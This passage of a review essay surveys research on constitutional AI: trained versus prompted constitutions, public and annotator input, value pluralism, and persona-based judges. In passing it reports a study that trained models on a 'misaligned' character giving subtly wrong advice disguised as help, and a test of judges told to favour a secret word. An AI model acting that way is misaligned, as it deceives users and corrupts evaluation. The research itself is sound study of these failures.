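Both copies trained on 11,230 conversations about harm. The principles determined which of two existing answers the model should prefer, and no answers were critiqued or revised. A separate copy of Llama then compared each trained model's answers to 300 new requests with answers from the model before training. It did this once for each of the 58 principles. A win rate of 50% would mean training had made no difference.

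The average win rate was 45.5% for the model with 58 principles and 45.9% for the model with 15. By this measure, training on the constitution made the answers fit its principles slightly worse. Win rates varied widely by principle, though. Both models won about 63% of comparisons under a principle against aggression, but less than a quarter under one about ethical sensitivity.

Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that models learn specific principles about what to avoid more easily than abstract principles about what to promote. The ethical sensitivity principle is an exception, since they classify it as negatively framed. The models may instead have mainly learnt caution from conversations about harm, which would make their answers less aggressive but also less friendly. Both models won only about a quarter of comparisons under a principle that favours friendly answers.

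Including a principle in the text seems to have made little difference. Five of the 15 selected principles were among the ten that the models followed best, and four were among the ten they followed worst. The model with 15 principles won 63.3% of comparisons under a principle about caution with medical advice that was not in its text, while the model whose text included that principle won 62%. The two models' win rates differed by at most 6 percentage points on each of these twenty principles.

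On separate safety tests, the model with the shorter text resisted more jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), scoring 0.68 against 0.58, and refused misuse about as well (0.69 against 0.70). Most of the long text was therefore redundant, at least for this model and these conversations. Because the 15 principles came from the 58, the experiment cannot show what a text with different content would have done.

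A developer who selects principles before training, keeping those that best predict human choices, could also end up with the ones a model learns least well. Kyrychenko and colleagues compared the choices a model makes under each principle with choices people had made, and found that positive wording raised the odds of a match by 27%.

### A text in the prompt

A developer can also put the constitution in the model's instructions and train nothing. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedConstBench*, tested this with ten open models and 400 clinical dilemmas, which Claude had drafted and people had checked. Each model answered every dilemma four times: with no constitution, with the American Medical Association's principles, with the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health, and with a short "first, do no harm" instruction. The other nine models scored each answer from 0 to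 2 on four principles of medical ethics. Averaging their published scores over the ten models gives:

| Text in the prompt | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | 1.77 | 1.89 | 1.36 |
| American Medical Association | 1.73 | 1.79 | 1.93 | 1.42 |
| World Health Organization | 1.73 | 1.77 | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| "First, do no harm" | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.88 | 1.33 |

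The choice of constitution changed the scores for justice and autonomy but hardly affected those for doing good and avoiding harm. One reason is that the models already scored close to the maximum on doing good. Answers score higher if they consider the patient's preferences or the fair distribution of resources, so a higher score may mean that a model mentions these things more often, not that it would decide a case differently.

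The same text could help one model and harm another. The World Health Organization's guidance gave eight of the ten models their best overall score and raised the score of MiMo-7B, a small model from Xiaomi, from 1.52 to 1.71. But it lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 1.57 to 1.25. Llama-3-8B did worse on all four principles, including doing good, which suggests that its answers got worse overall rather than shifting towards the values in the guidance. On 400 questions from another collection, the same guidance slightly raised Llama-3-8B's score.

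Every model was prompted with every text, so the design is factorial and the variation in the 40 overall scores can be divided by source. Differences between models account for 57% of it and differences between texts for 9%. The remaining 34% comes from texts affecting models differently, along with any noise. Excluding Llama-3-8B changes the shares to 46% for models, 34% for texts and 20% for the remainder, so the text matters considerably more, though still less than the model.

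### Prompting compared with training

The effect of a prompt may not last. For *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote eleven constitutions, each describing a character in about ten first-person statements. The characters include a humorous assistant, a loving one, and a misaligned one that gives harmful advice disguised as help. They gave each character to three small models, versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma that already had ordinary assistant training.

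A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote answers in character, and the researchers trained the small model to prefer these to its usual answers. The small model then wrote descriptions of its new character and held conversations with a copy of itself, and the researchers trained it further on both.

To compare this with prompting, Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally. Models with the constitution only in their prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, while the trained models more often stayed in character. GLM 4.5 Air rated the trained models' answers more coherent in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma.

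Results from prompting are an uncertain guide to where a training loop would end, because a prompted assistant has to interpret the constitution itself each time it answers. In training, the critic or teacher interprets it, and the assistant only needs to learn from the results. Llama-3-8B, which did so badly with the World Health Organization's guidance in its prompt, might do better if a stronger model applied the guidance during training. It would then also pick up the stronger model's interpretation.

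### Two constitutions from the same choices

How much depends on the interpreting model is easiest to see when researchers run constitutional AI backwards. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from a record of which of two answers people preferred and look for principles that would explain the choices. A language model proposes principles, and the aim is to find the constitution *c*, with at most *n* principles, that maximises

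agreement(people's choices, choices of model *M* under *c*).

The interpreting model, *M*, is part of the definition. A constitution that is best for one model need not be best for another.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the method to PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences in conversations with language models. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each derived a constitution from the data and used it to predict choices that neither had seen. DeepSeek was right 65.7% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 66.0%, but their constitutions had little in common. DeepSeek's principles favoured answers that express understanding of the user's concern or fully embody a character, while GPT-4o-mini's favoured answers that invite the user to elaborate or give practical advice on cash flow. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because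 the accuracies matched, so the example shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

Several sets of principles may fit the same choices equally well, or neither model may have relied much on its text. Half of DeepSeek's principles applied to no more than about 2% of the comparisons it derived them from, so it had to decide many cases by its own judgment. Clifford and colleagues suspect that judge models often fill gaps this way. Either way, the 66% measures a constitution together with the model interpreting it. A developer who tests a constitution with one model and then uses another as the critic has not tested the combination that will train the assistant.

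Clifford and colleagues also had six models apply the same principles to the same pairs of answers. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time. A single model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time when it repeated the task. Inconsistency within a single model could therefore account for most of the disagreement between models, and using a different model added about 8 points.

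The stronger models agreed more often. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed 80% of the time, about as often as a model agrees with itself, while pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed only 65% to 67% of the time. Weak models may therefore account for part of the dependence on the interpreter. But the derived principles were often narrow, such as a preference for bullet points. Broad principles leave more room for disagreement, as when Zhang and colleagues' three evaluators reached different verdicts under OpenAI's specification.

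### Why different texts may be alike in effect

When one model interprets two constitutions, its understanding of "harmful" or "fair" affects the results under both. A model that hardly recognises disloyalty as a fault may miss it under both a principle against harm and one about good character. Averaging the results from the two constitutions does not remove this bias.

The texts may also have common sources. Huang and colleagues started their Polis discussion with 21 example statements, seven of which came directly from principles in Anthropic's constitution. They doubt that this made much difference, since participants eventually had 275 statements to vote on. The rule for selecting statements probably mattered more. Ranking by consensus removes the statements that divide the groups, and those statements could have made the public text differ most from Anthropic's. Two countries that disagree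 about a great deal might produce similar constitutions under this rule, because each would keep only what nearly all its people accept.

Maiya and colleagues wrote all eleven of their constitutions themselves and refined them after testing early models. The medical texts in *MedConstBench* come from separate bodies, but the American Medical Association and the World Health Organization both work within modern medicine. A patient who rejects its assumptions would find little support in either.

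Before paying for separate training runs, a developer could have one critic apply both constitutions to a sample of requests and count how often its verdict changes. If the verdict is the same 95% of the time, the two constitutions are nearly equivalent for that critic.

### When the texts are opposed

A supporter of multiple constitutions could object that most of these experiments compared constitutions with similar aims. Constitutions with opposed aims do produce visibly different models. In *Open Character Training*, the misaligned character's constitution calls for advice that seems helpful but misleads. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 67.4% to 53.9% with this character, but only to 65.3% with the loving one. Maiya and colleagues suggest that the misaligned model had learnt to give subtly wrong answers, as its constitution directed. The starting model also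 mattered, since the misaligned version of Qwen scored 73.5%, almost the same as before training.

Findeis and colleagues found a similarly strong effect with prompting. They reversed every choice in a set of human preferences and derived short constitutions from the result. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% of the time with one. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so a constitution can overcome a model's leanings only if the model can follow it.

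Other visible differences are more superficial. When Maiya and colleagues asked several versions of Llama where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic, casual and poetic versions all declined to help with an illegal purchase, though they phrased their refusals differently. These answers suggest that the constitution hadn't changed what the model was willing to do.

Maiya and colleagues also found that a shared text can make different models more alike. They asked each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which, and had a judge identify its choice. From 25,000 choices, they ranked about 150 traits by how strongly the model preferred them. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training on the loving constitution and 0.87 after.

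This may be weaker evidence than it looks that a constitution can override differences between starting models, because GLM 4.5 Air wrote the example answers for all three models and also judged which traits they showed. The models may have converged on GLM's idea of a loving assistant, and another teacher using the same constitution might have given them different traits.

Even if the constitution's text caused the convergence, the finished assistant would still depend on a starting point, though less on the model and more on whoever wrote the constitution.

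### A test with competing constitutions

In a proper test, groups of people who disagree would write their constitutions separately, without shared examples or a rule that removes whatever is controversial. The developer would include many training requests for which the constitutions call for different answers. Critics from at least two model families would apply each constitution. People from each group, not the critics, would judge the finished assistants without knowing which constitution had produced which answer.

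The design would also need a model that learns from both texts at once, since separate models cannot show what happens when the principles conflict during training. Two constitutions and a merged version, two starting models, two critics and three runs of each combination would require 36 training runs. This is feasible for models as small as those Maiya and colleagues used, as they trained 33 combinations of model and character.

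None of these experiments meets all these conditions. *Open Character Training* comes closest because it has opposed texts and three starting models, but one team wrote every text and one model interpreted them all. Maiya and colleagues have released their code and training data, so other researchers could repeat two or three of the characters with a different teacher and a different judge. If the three models again became much more alike, and ended up close to where they did with GLM 4.5 Air as the teacher, the result would be mostly due to the constitution.

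## Can feedback from many people add what the models leave out?

Even with a new critic or a new constitution, a language model still judges what matters in each case. Feedback from people could add judgments that no current model would make. There is good evidence that people disagree where models do not, but developers lose much of that disagreement when they collect the feedback and combine it into one score.

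### Where people differ and models do not

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared ten models with commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The commenters had written 51,776 verdicts with reasons on 1,618 dilemmas. The researchers prompted each model for as many verdicts and reasons per dilemma as people had given. They used a classifier to extract the values in every reason and sorted these values into 60 groups.

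The ten values the models mentioned most made up 81.6% of all mentions in their reasons, while the people's top ten made up only 35.2% of theirs. Nine values were on both lists, so the models relied on much the same values as people do but rarely used others. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of the people's.

The gap is smaller within a single dilemma. On a scale where 0 means that every reason mentions the same value and 1 means that all values are equally common, people scored 0.57 on average and the models 0.46. Some of the human variety may also reflect style, since a commenter can focus on one odd detail where a model writes a general justification. People who volunteer opinions on Reddit are also not a representative sample of the public.

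Pooling the models recovered little of the human disagreement. The share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by an average of 25 percentage points for the best single models and 22 for a panel of all the models. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the panel was off by about 30 points. The models came much closer to people's verdicts when Russo and colleagues gave them values sampled from people's own reasons on similar topics, so models can use human variety when someone supplies it.

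A survey with better samples supports the same conclusion. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, a team mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, the researchers selected three of the answers to differ on one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to self-expression.

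In every country, people's scores were spread around the middle, with many towards each extreme. In English, all 21 models tested gave answers that were almost entirely secular and self-expressive. These answers fell in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. The tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

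Chance explains part of the spread in people's scores, but it cannot explain why all 21 models lean the same way. If the requests divided evenly between the two dimensions, each person's score on a dimension rests on about seven choices. Someone who picked at random among the three selected answers would score below 0.3 or above 0.7 on a 0-to-1 scale about a quarter of the time.

### Three roles for annotators

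Whether people's differences can change the starting point depends on what the developer wants from them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people who rate or compare a model's answers:

- In **extension**, annotators apply the designers' views to cases that the designers have no time to judge.
- In **evidence**, they tell the designers something new, either about a fact or about what a community believes.
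- In **authority**, a representative group decides how the system should behave, and the designers have a reason to comply even when they disagree.

Each role calls for different people and different checks:

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | As noise around the designers' view |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | As error, which a majority may correct |
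| Evidence about a community | A representative pool, or good judges of public opinion | As part of what the developer wants to measure |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | As a dispute to settle by a fair rule |

Using annotators to extend the designers' views cannot make the result depend less on the designers, because annotators who do this well reproduce those views. Adding more annotators would only make the reproduction more accurate.

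The evidence people provide bears most directly on starting-point dependence. If many people report that neighbours in their town share open networks, the developer learns of a reasonable starting point that the critics leave out. Human errors also seem to overlap less than models' errors, according to Kohli's estimates. However, feedback can show what a community believes without showing that the community is right, and feedback from a representative sample will reflect any common prejudice.

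Giving a group authority changes who chooses the starting point. The assistant may depend on the group's decision as much as it once depended on the developer's, but users may have better reason to accept the group's. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no such authority. A group has it only if it is representative and the designers agree to be bound by its decision.

A developer can slip from one role into another without noticing. If a company asks people for their own views on open networks, then drops annotators who often disagree with its answer key, it has gone back to extension. The people it drops may be the ones who had something to add.

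### Which answers people get to see

Feedback can first lose variety in the choice of annotators. Someone in rural India who reads only Hindi could have taken part in the Meta survey, but not in a study that requires English. Feedback can also lose variety in the choice of answers that annotators compare, which usually come from a language model.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes four secular answers, a religious annotator can only pick the least unsuitable, and the developer doesn't learn that the annotator would have preferred a religious answer.

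Models often leave out some values. When they wrote four answers to a request by repeated random sampling, the usual method, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Raising the randomness of the sampling did not reliably help, because answers can differ in wording and still express the same values.

To solve this, the researchers used negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely. They asked a single model to write four answers together that represented diverse values. Although the prompt didn't mention the two dimensions, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer to 53%.

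They also tested whether a model could learn a preference for either end of each dimension, using one prompting method and three training methods. All four methods did poorly with ordinary sets of answers, including the original answers from 21 models in PRISM, the dataset of conversations that Clifford and colleagues used. All four did much better with the new sets, so asking one model for varied answers was more useful for revealing human differences than collecting ordinary answers from 21 models.

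Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can study how people disagree about the same choice.

Even so, a model generates every option. Zhang and colleagues argue that models have learned about these values but do not express them by default. This is plausible for well-documented differences, such as those between religious and secular outlooks, but less certain for local customs that appear rarely in the training text. A model trained on little text about shared village networks may produce a caricature of the argument for them, which people who hold that view may reject.

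### Principles from people's own reasons

People can go beyond the options they are given if they explain their choices. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a nonsense request, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers asked the user to clarify, and the annotator preferred the longer one. The annotator wrote that the shorter answer seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the request in English. A model that saw only the choice might instead infer a principle in favour of detail.

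The researchers therefore derive constitutions from the reasons annotators gave for their choices in the HelpSteer2 dataset and from what PRISM participants wrote about how AI should behave in general. General statements can include concerns that seldom come up in comparisons, since nobody complains about abusive answers if the model never gives any. The HelpSteer2 reasons were mostly about directness and correct answers, while fairness, tone and safety came up far more often in the PRISM statements.

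A language model then turns this material into principles. It rewrites each statement in a standard form, and an algorithm groups similar statements. The model summarises the most central statements in each group, and the researchers keep the summaries with the best scores. For the general statements, they chose a grouping method meant to keep different views represented, with at least three statements in each group. But the final scores favour the most typical summaries, as a rough measure of consensus. This could remove unusual views, much as the consensus threshold did in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

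Rewriting feedback as principles can also lose some of what people asked for. In one published example, a participant asked for a friendly AI that avoids vile answers, remembers past conversations and is always respectful. GPT-4.1 turned this into three principles and left out respect. Another participant probably supplied that principle, but one that few people suggest might be lost entirely.

Participants preferred the finished constitution to one derived from choices alone, both for themselves and for general use, and considered it more pluralistic. But the finished constitution drew on general statements as well as reasons, so the comparison does not show how much the reasons contributed. The evidence that the finished constitution changes an assistant's behavior is weaker than the evidence that people like it. Models trained on the two constitutions scored about the same on benchmarks,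 though the one trained on the finished constitution put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

### What OpenAI changed

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI tried to incorporate public feedback into the specification it uses for its own models. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on contested subjects. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, ranked the same answers according to the specification.

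People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure depends on which model does the interpreting, as Clifford and colleagues' derived constitutions do. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had already learnt from human preference data, which may have brought its interpretation closer to people's views.

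A researcher and a reasoning model separately drafted changes where the gaps were widest. Only the researcher noticed that participants would want the assistant to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the project, one adopted change clarified that the assistant may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the party or politician, as long as it does not manipulate people by exploiting their characteristics. OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that many participants supported. It considered political content tailored to individuals too risky and wanted more research on safeguards before allowing erotica for adults.

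In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treated the public as a source of evidence and kept the authority for itself. It had reasons to, since participants judged single answers and did not have to consider the possible effects of millions of targeted political messages. But on these examples, the survey clarified a rule that was already close to what people wanted and left the larger disagreements unresolved.

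### How pooling removes disagreement

The same participants also rated criteria for a good answer, from −10 to 10, and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides these data in two versions. The full version keeps all usable criteria, about 15 per request, even when they conflict. The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that do not conflict.

For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes the criteria that the answer should explain the Islamic context and should avoid religious commentary unless asked. The core version includes neither. Its criteria are a neutral tone, evidence, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues say the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

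In a follow-up test with new answers, scores from both versions matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three quarters of the pairs. The two versions agreed with each other about 90% of the time, but this is only weak evidence that the criteria missing from the core version hardly matter, because the full score also uses each criterion's average rating. If half the participants rate a criterion at 8 and half at −8, the average is zero, the same as for a criterion that nobody cares about. Both versions were less accurate for individuals, predicting a person's choice between two answers only a little over 60% of the time.

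Training can remove disagreement even if the data preserve it. Suppose 60% of people want an assistant to explain how to join an open network and 40% want it to refuse. A majority vote records only the larger group's view. Coyne recommends keeping the percentages when the aim is to learn what a community believes. But even with the percentages, reinforcement learning would teach the assistant to explain almost every time, as with the locked router. To preserve the smaller group's view, the developer has to train for something else, such as an assistant that first asks whether the network is meant for sharing.

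### Constitutions that record dissent

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose to keep disagreements in the constitution. They focus on national models, using Denmark as their example, and want citizens to revise the constitution repeatedly. A deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision is underdetermined if the constitution deliberately leaves it to the context in which people use the model, for instance because laws differ between countries.

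A contested provision has a main wording and at least one minority wording, each with a record of who supported it and why. For example, the main wording might treat every household network as private, while a minority wording treats an open network as shared where that is the custom. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement persists after informed discussion, is shared by a group rather than held only by individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The same body drafts every wording, so that the minority's text is as well written as the main one. If one group's position is always the minority wording, readers can see this and ask whether another group has taken control of the process.

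This would keep reasonable starting points that a consensus rule deletes. Beltoft and colleagues leave it to the developers who train and deploy the assistant to decide whether those starting points influence it. If the critic always applies the main wording, the minority wording will have no effect on training. A developer could instead have the critic apply each wording in turn and teach the assistant to present both positions, or train a version for places where the minority custom applies.

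The only experiment so far simulates the revision process. In the simulation, the constitution stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the deliberative body acted in good faith. This is evidence that the process resists sabotage, but nobody has yet trained a model on such a constitution to see whether minority views survive.

### Models that speak for people

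Most people do not have time for long deliberations. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents as their representatives. An agent interviews someone and argues for their views in a discussion with other agents, while another model drafts the policy. In the experiments each agent represented an individual, but agents could also represent organisations or political viewpoints.

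In the main study, 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average satisfaction was 7.6 when they took part in the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and then decided alone.

Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness between the single AI and direct participation. The 68% comes from a questionnaire participants completed after each process. Agents closed less of the satisfaction gap on the other two measures, judging by the effect sizes: about 58% in the final side-by-side comparison and 40% in ratings during the discussions.

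No participant discussed the budget with another human, because AI personas supplied all the other views. Satisfaction also does not show whether the agents preserved people's differences. Participants generally said their agents had represented them accurately, but one felt that theirs had been "steamrolled".

A representative built on a language model can bring back the shared part that people were supposed to correct. An interview never covers everything, and the agent has to fill the gaps from what it learnt in training. Suppose that on a scale of caution, person *i* stands at *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, the model leans towards *g*, and the agent argues for

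*w* × *x*<sub>*i*</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *g*,

where *w* is the weight of the person's own view. With *w* = 0.6 and *g* = 7, agents for two people at 2 and 8 would argue for 4 and 7.6. The distance between the two shrinks from 6 to 3.6, and their average rises from 5 to 5.8. If a whole population averages 5, its agents will average 5.8 however many there are.

The experiments contain some signs of this. In 1,000 discussions, agents representing simulated people had to write a policy on swarms of AI agents, and every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. Anthis and colleagues switched the task to budgets because a fixed total forces a conflict. They also cite earlier work in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards their model's own leanings during a debate.

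The choice of model and instructions mattered as well. In almost 6,000 simulated budget discussions, people had more influence on the result if their agent ran on Claude Opus 5 and less if it ran on Mistral Large. Longer messages and a less cooperative manner also increased influence. Agents still moved the budget towards the preferences of the people they represented, so some human input survived. To measure how much, researchers could give the same interviews to agents built on different models and compare the positions they take. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human participation, not to replace it.

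### A sample of people is also a starting point

Someone has to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine their answers, so a sceptic could say that a human sample only replaces one chosen starting point with another. Beltoft and colleagues partly agree. They say that the people who design a participatory process make value judgments before any participant has authorised them to, and that constitutional conventions have always had the same problem.

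Choosing annotators is also only one of many decisions. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) list decisions throughout development that could take collective input, including whether to build a system, what text to train it on and what to reward. A survey about finished answers leaves most of these to the developer. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council could decide how much weight each group gets, but someone would have to choose the council's members.

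The best reply is that other people can inspect a human sample. A developer can publish who took part, what they saw and how they answered, and its critics can recruit a different sample and compare the results. It is much easier to identify whom OpenAI's survey left out, such as everyone who cannot read English, than to identify whose views are missing from the text that trained GPT-5. Replacing that text would also mean training a new model, whereas a swap test on people can begin before any training, by asking a second sample the same questions and counting how often the pooled answer changes.

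Inspecting the published records may not uncover every problem with a sample. A sample balanced by age, gender and education may still include nobody who shares a network with neighbours, and the records would not show this unless someone had thought to ask. Some participants may also let a language model answer for them, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected in their pilot. A second sample recruited online would probably have the same problem, so at least one comparison group should answer in person.

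## Does asking a critic to take an outside perspective give it a different starting point?

Recruiting people to criticise an answer takes time and money, so a developer may prefer to have one model do it from several points of view. Suppose a café owner asks how to find out which staff browse the internet during their shifts, and the assistant explains how to log every device on the café's wifi for a month without telling anyone. If the critic isn't asked to take a particular perspective, it might object that this invades the staff's privacy.

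If told to judge as a utilitarian, the same model might object that the damage to trust from secret logging would outweigh the working time saved, and suggest blocking a few sites instead. As a Taoist, it might warn that tight control encourages evasion and advise the owner to talk to the staff. As a labour lawyer, it might note that the law may require the owner to notify employees, and that a tribunal might reject evidence collected in secret. *Enhancing Self-Correction in Large Language Models through Multi-Perspective Reflection* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning problems, using separate prompts to direct a model to different weaknesses in its solution.

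All three critiques use things the model already knew but might not have mentioned. If its training text contained little about employment law in the owner's country, the prompt cannot supply that knowledge. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, argues more generally that when an error comes from a gap in a model's knowledge, the model's own feedback cannot identify what is missing.

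Asking for an outside perspective also doesn't change the model's standard for a good critique. If it learnt from raters that critiques should be balanced and constructive, all three critics may recommend a frank conversation, whereas a real labour lawyer might simply tell the owner to stop.

### Noticing a consideration and giving it weight

A perspective prompt could change what a critic notices, how much weight it gives to what it notices, or both. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the two by having 21 models compare pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. When two models preferred different answers overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, after the researchers excluded two unreliable models and any judgment that changed with the order of the answers. For example, 19 models split 11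 to 8 over two answers giving advice on home workouts, but all 19 found the same answer more specific, and all 18 that judged insight consistently found the other more insightful. Agreement was lower on some attributes that strongly influenced the models' choices, such as factual accuracy (64%).

Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute. The weights were stable within a model but differed between models, even between models from the same developer. Google's Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness, while its Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness.

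Naming the important attributes in a prompt did not reliably change these weights as intended. When its prompt listed six attributes, a small Qwen model matched the reference choices more often, but its weights moved further from the ones that best predicted those choices. Cao and colleagues did not test personas, but a perspective prompt also brings up considerations without setting how much each one counts. The café owner's critic could mention unfair dismissal and still rate the answer as acceptable.

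### How EigenBench measures judges and answers

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can show how a persona changes a model's judgments. The method uses a constitution, a set of scenarios and a group of models, each with or without a persona. Two models answer a scenario without seeing the constitution. A third reads the constitution, writes a reflection on each answer, and then picks the better one or declares a tie. This third model also compares the answers in the opposite order, and the researchers record a tie if its two verdicts conflict.

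From many such comparisons, they estimate a list of numbers for each model's answers, called its disposition *v*, and another for each judge, called its lens *u*. Leaving ties aside, the odds that judge *i* prefers model *j* to model *k* are

exp(*u*<sub>*i*</sub> · *v*<sub>*j*</sub>) / exp(*u*<sub>*i*</sub> · *v*<sub>*k*</sub>).

Suppose two models have dispositions (2, 1) and (1, 2), where the first number might reflect warmth and the second respect for people's dignity. A judge with the lens (1, 0) considers only warmth and prefers the first model by odds of about 2.7 to 1, while a judge with the lens (0, 1) prefers the second by the same odds.

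The last step combines the judges. Let *T*<sub>*ij*</sub> be the probability that judge *i* would choose model *j*'s answer as the best in the group. The scores *t* then satisfy

*t*<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub> *T*<sub>*ij*</sub>,

so a model's judgments count for more if its own answers score well. Suppose model A gives 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to model B, while B gives 0.3 to A and 0.7 to itself. A simple average would give B a score of 0.55, but the weighted score is 0.57. When the constitution concerns kindness, the models that the group considers kind therefore have the most say over what kindness is. Chang and colleagues accept that this makes less sense for some traits, since a plain-spoken model may be no better at recognising plain speech.

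### What the 79% measures

Chang and colleagues gave five models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, five personas each: utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic, corporate, and a neutral one with no prompt. The 25 combinations answered questions and judged one another's answers for "universal kindness". Personas explained 79% of the variance in scores, and the underlying models explained 21%.

These scores measure how kind the judges found each combination's answers, not how the combinations judged, so the result does not mean that a persona determines four fifths of a critic's verdict.

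The prompts also included much of what the constitution was used to test. The utilitarian prompt describes a "helpful and kind assistant", the Taoist prompt specifies "gentle and kind guidance", and the empathetic prompt specifies compassion, whereas the corporate prompt emphasises efficiency. Models that followed these instructions would get different scores for kindness.

The calculation may also overstate the personas' effect. Chang and colleagues attribute to the models only the differences between the models' average scores. They attribute everything else to the personas, including any effect a persona has on some models but not others. In the earlier example, where two constitutions had opposite effects on two base models, this calculation would attribute all the variance to the constitutions, even though the two constitutions had the same average score. The 79% is therefore an upper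 limit on the share of variance that personas explain regardless of the model.

Prompts can change a model's answers a lot. In another EigenBench test, a small Llama model scored 1426 for lovingness without a prompt and 1579 with the loving constitution from *Open Character Training* in its prompt. A version trained on that constitution scored 1573.

### Historical figures as judges

In a separate experiment on judging, Chang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the personas of 20 historical figures and plotted their lenses under the kindness constitution. Secular figures such as Richard Feynman and Lenin were at one end and Pope Francis was at the other. The same model therefore applied the same text differently depending on which persona it was given.

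Still, the judges had much in common. Every lens had two positive coordinates, so an answerer who did better on both dimensions would do better with all 20 judges. Nietzsche attacked the morality of compassion, but even his persona favored both dimensions, perhaps because it had to apply a constitution about kindness. The order of the lenses may also reflect the model's stereotypes of religious and secular people, since Chang and colleagues did not compare the personas' verdicts with real people's.

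This experiment used only one model, so it cannot show whether a persona changes a critic more than a new model would. The test with 25 combinations could help answer that. Chang and colleagues plotted the lenses from that test but divided up only the variance in scores. A similar calculation on each judge's row of *T* would show how much of the variation in judging came from the persona.

A persona can also fail to follow explicit instructions about how to judge. To test whether models could cheat, Chang and colleagues told copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to prefer any answer that contained a secret word, but the copies did not always do so.

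Seven people, including some of the study's authors, also judged answers from eight models without personas. The average distance between two people's judgments was 0.313, the same as between a person and a model. Chang and colleagues conclude that models approximate people about as well as people approximate one another. However, their published formula includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros, the average between people is 0.366, so the people differed more from one another than from the models. Personas might reproduce some of that variety, but this comparison did not test that.

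### Recognising a value and holding it

Huang and colleagues found nearly identical priorities in ten models' answers to Reddit dilemmas. They also used the same questions to test how well four of those models could take on a value. In one condition, the model had to choose the action that best matched a named value. In the other, it had to impersonate someone who strongly held that value and choose as that person would.

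The models chose the matching action 88.7% of the time in the first condition and less often in the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9 percentage points on average and 6.6 points for achievement. Huang and colleagues call this drop role-play resistance, but the models could also be playing the role realistically. Someone who values achievement also cares about other things and would sometimes pass up the ambitious option, which the scoring counts as an error.

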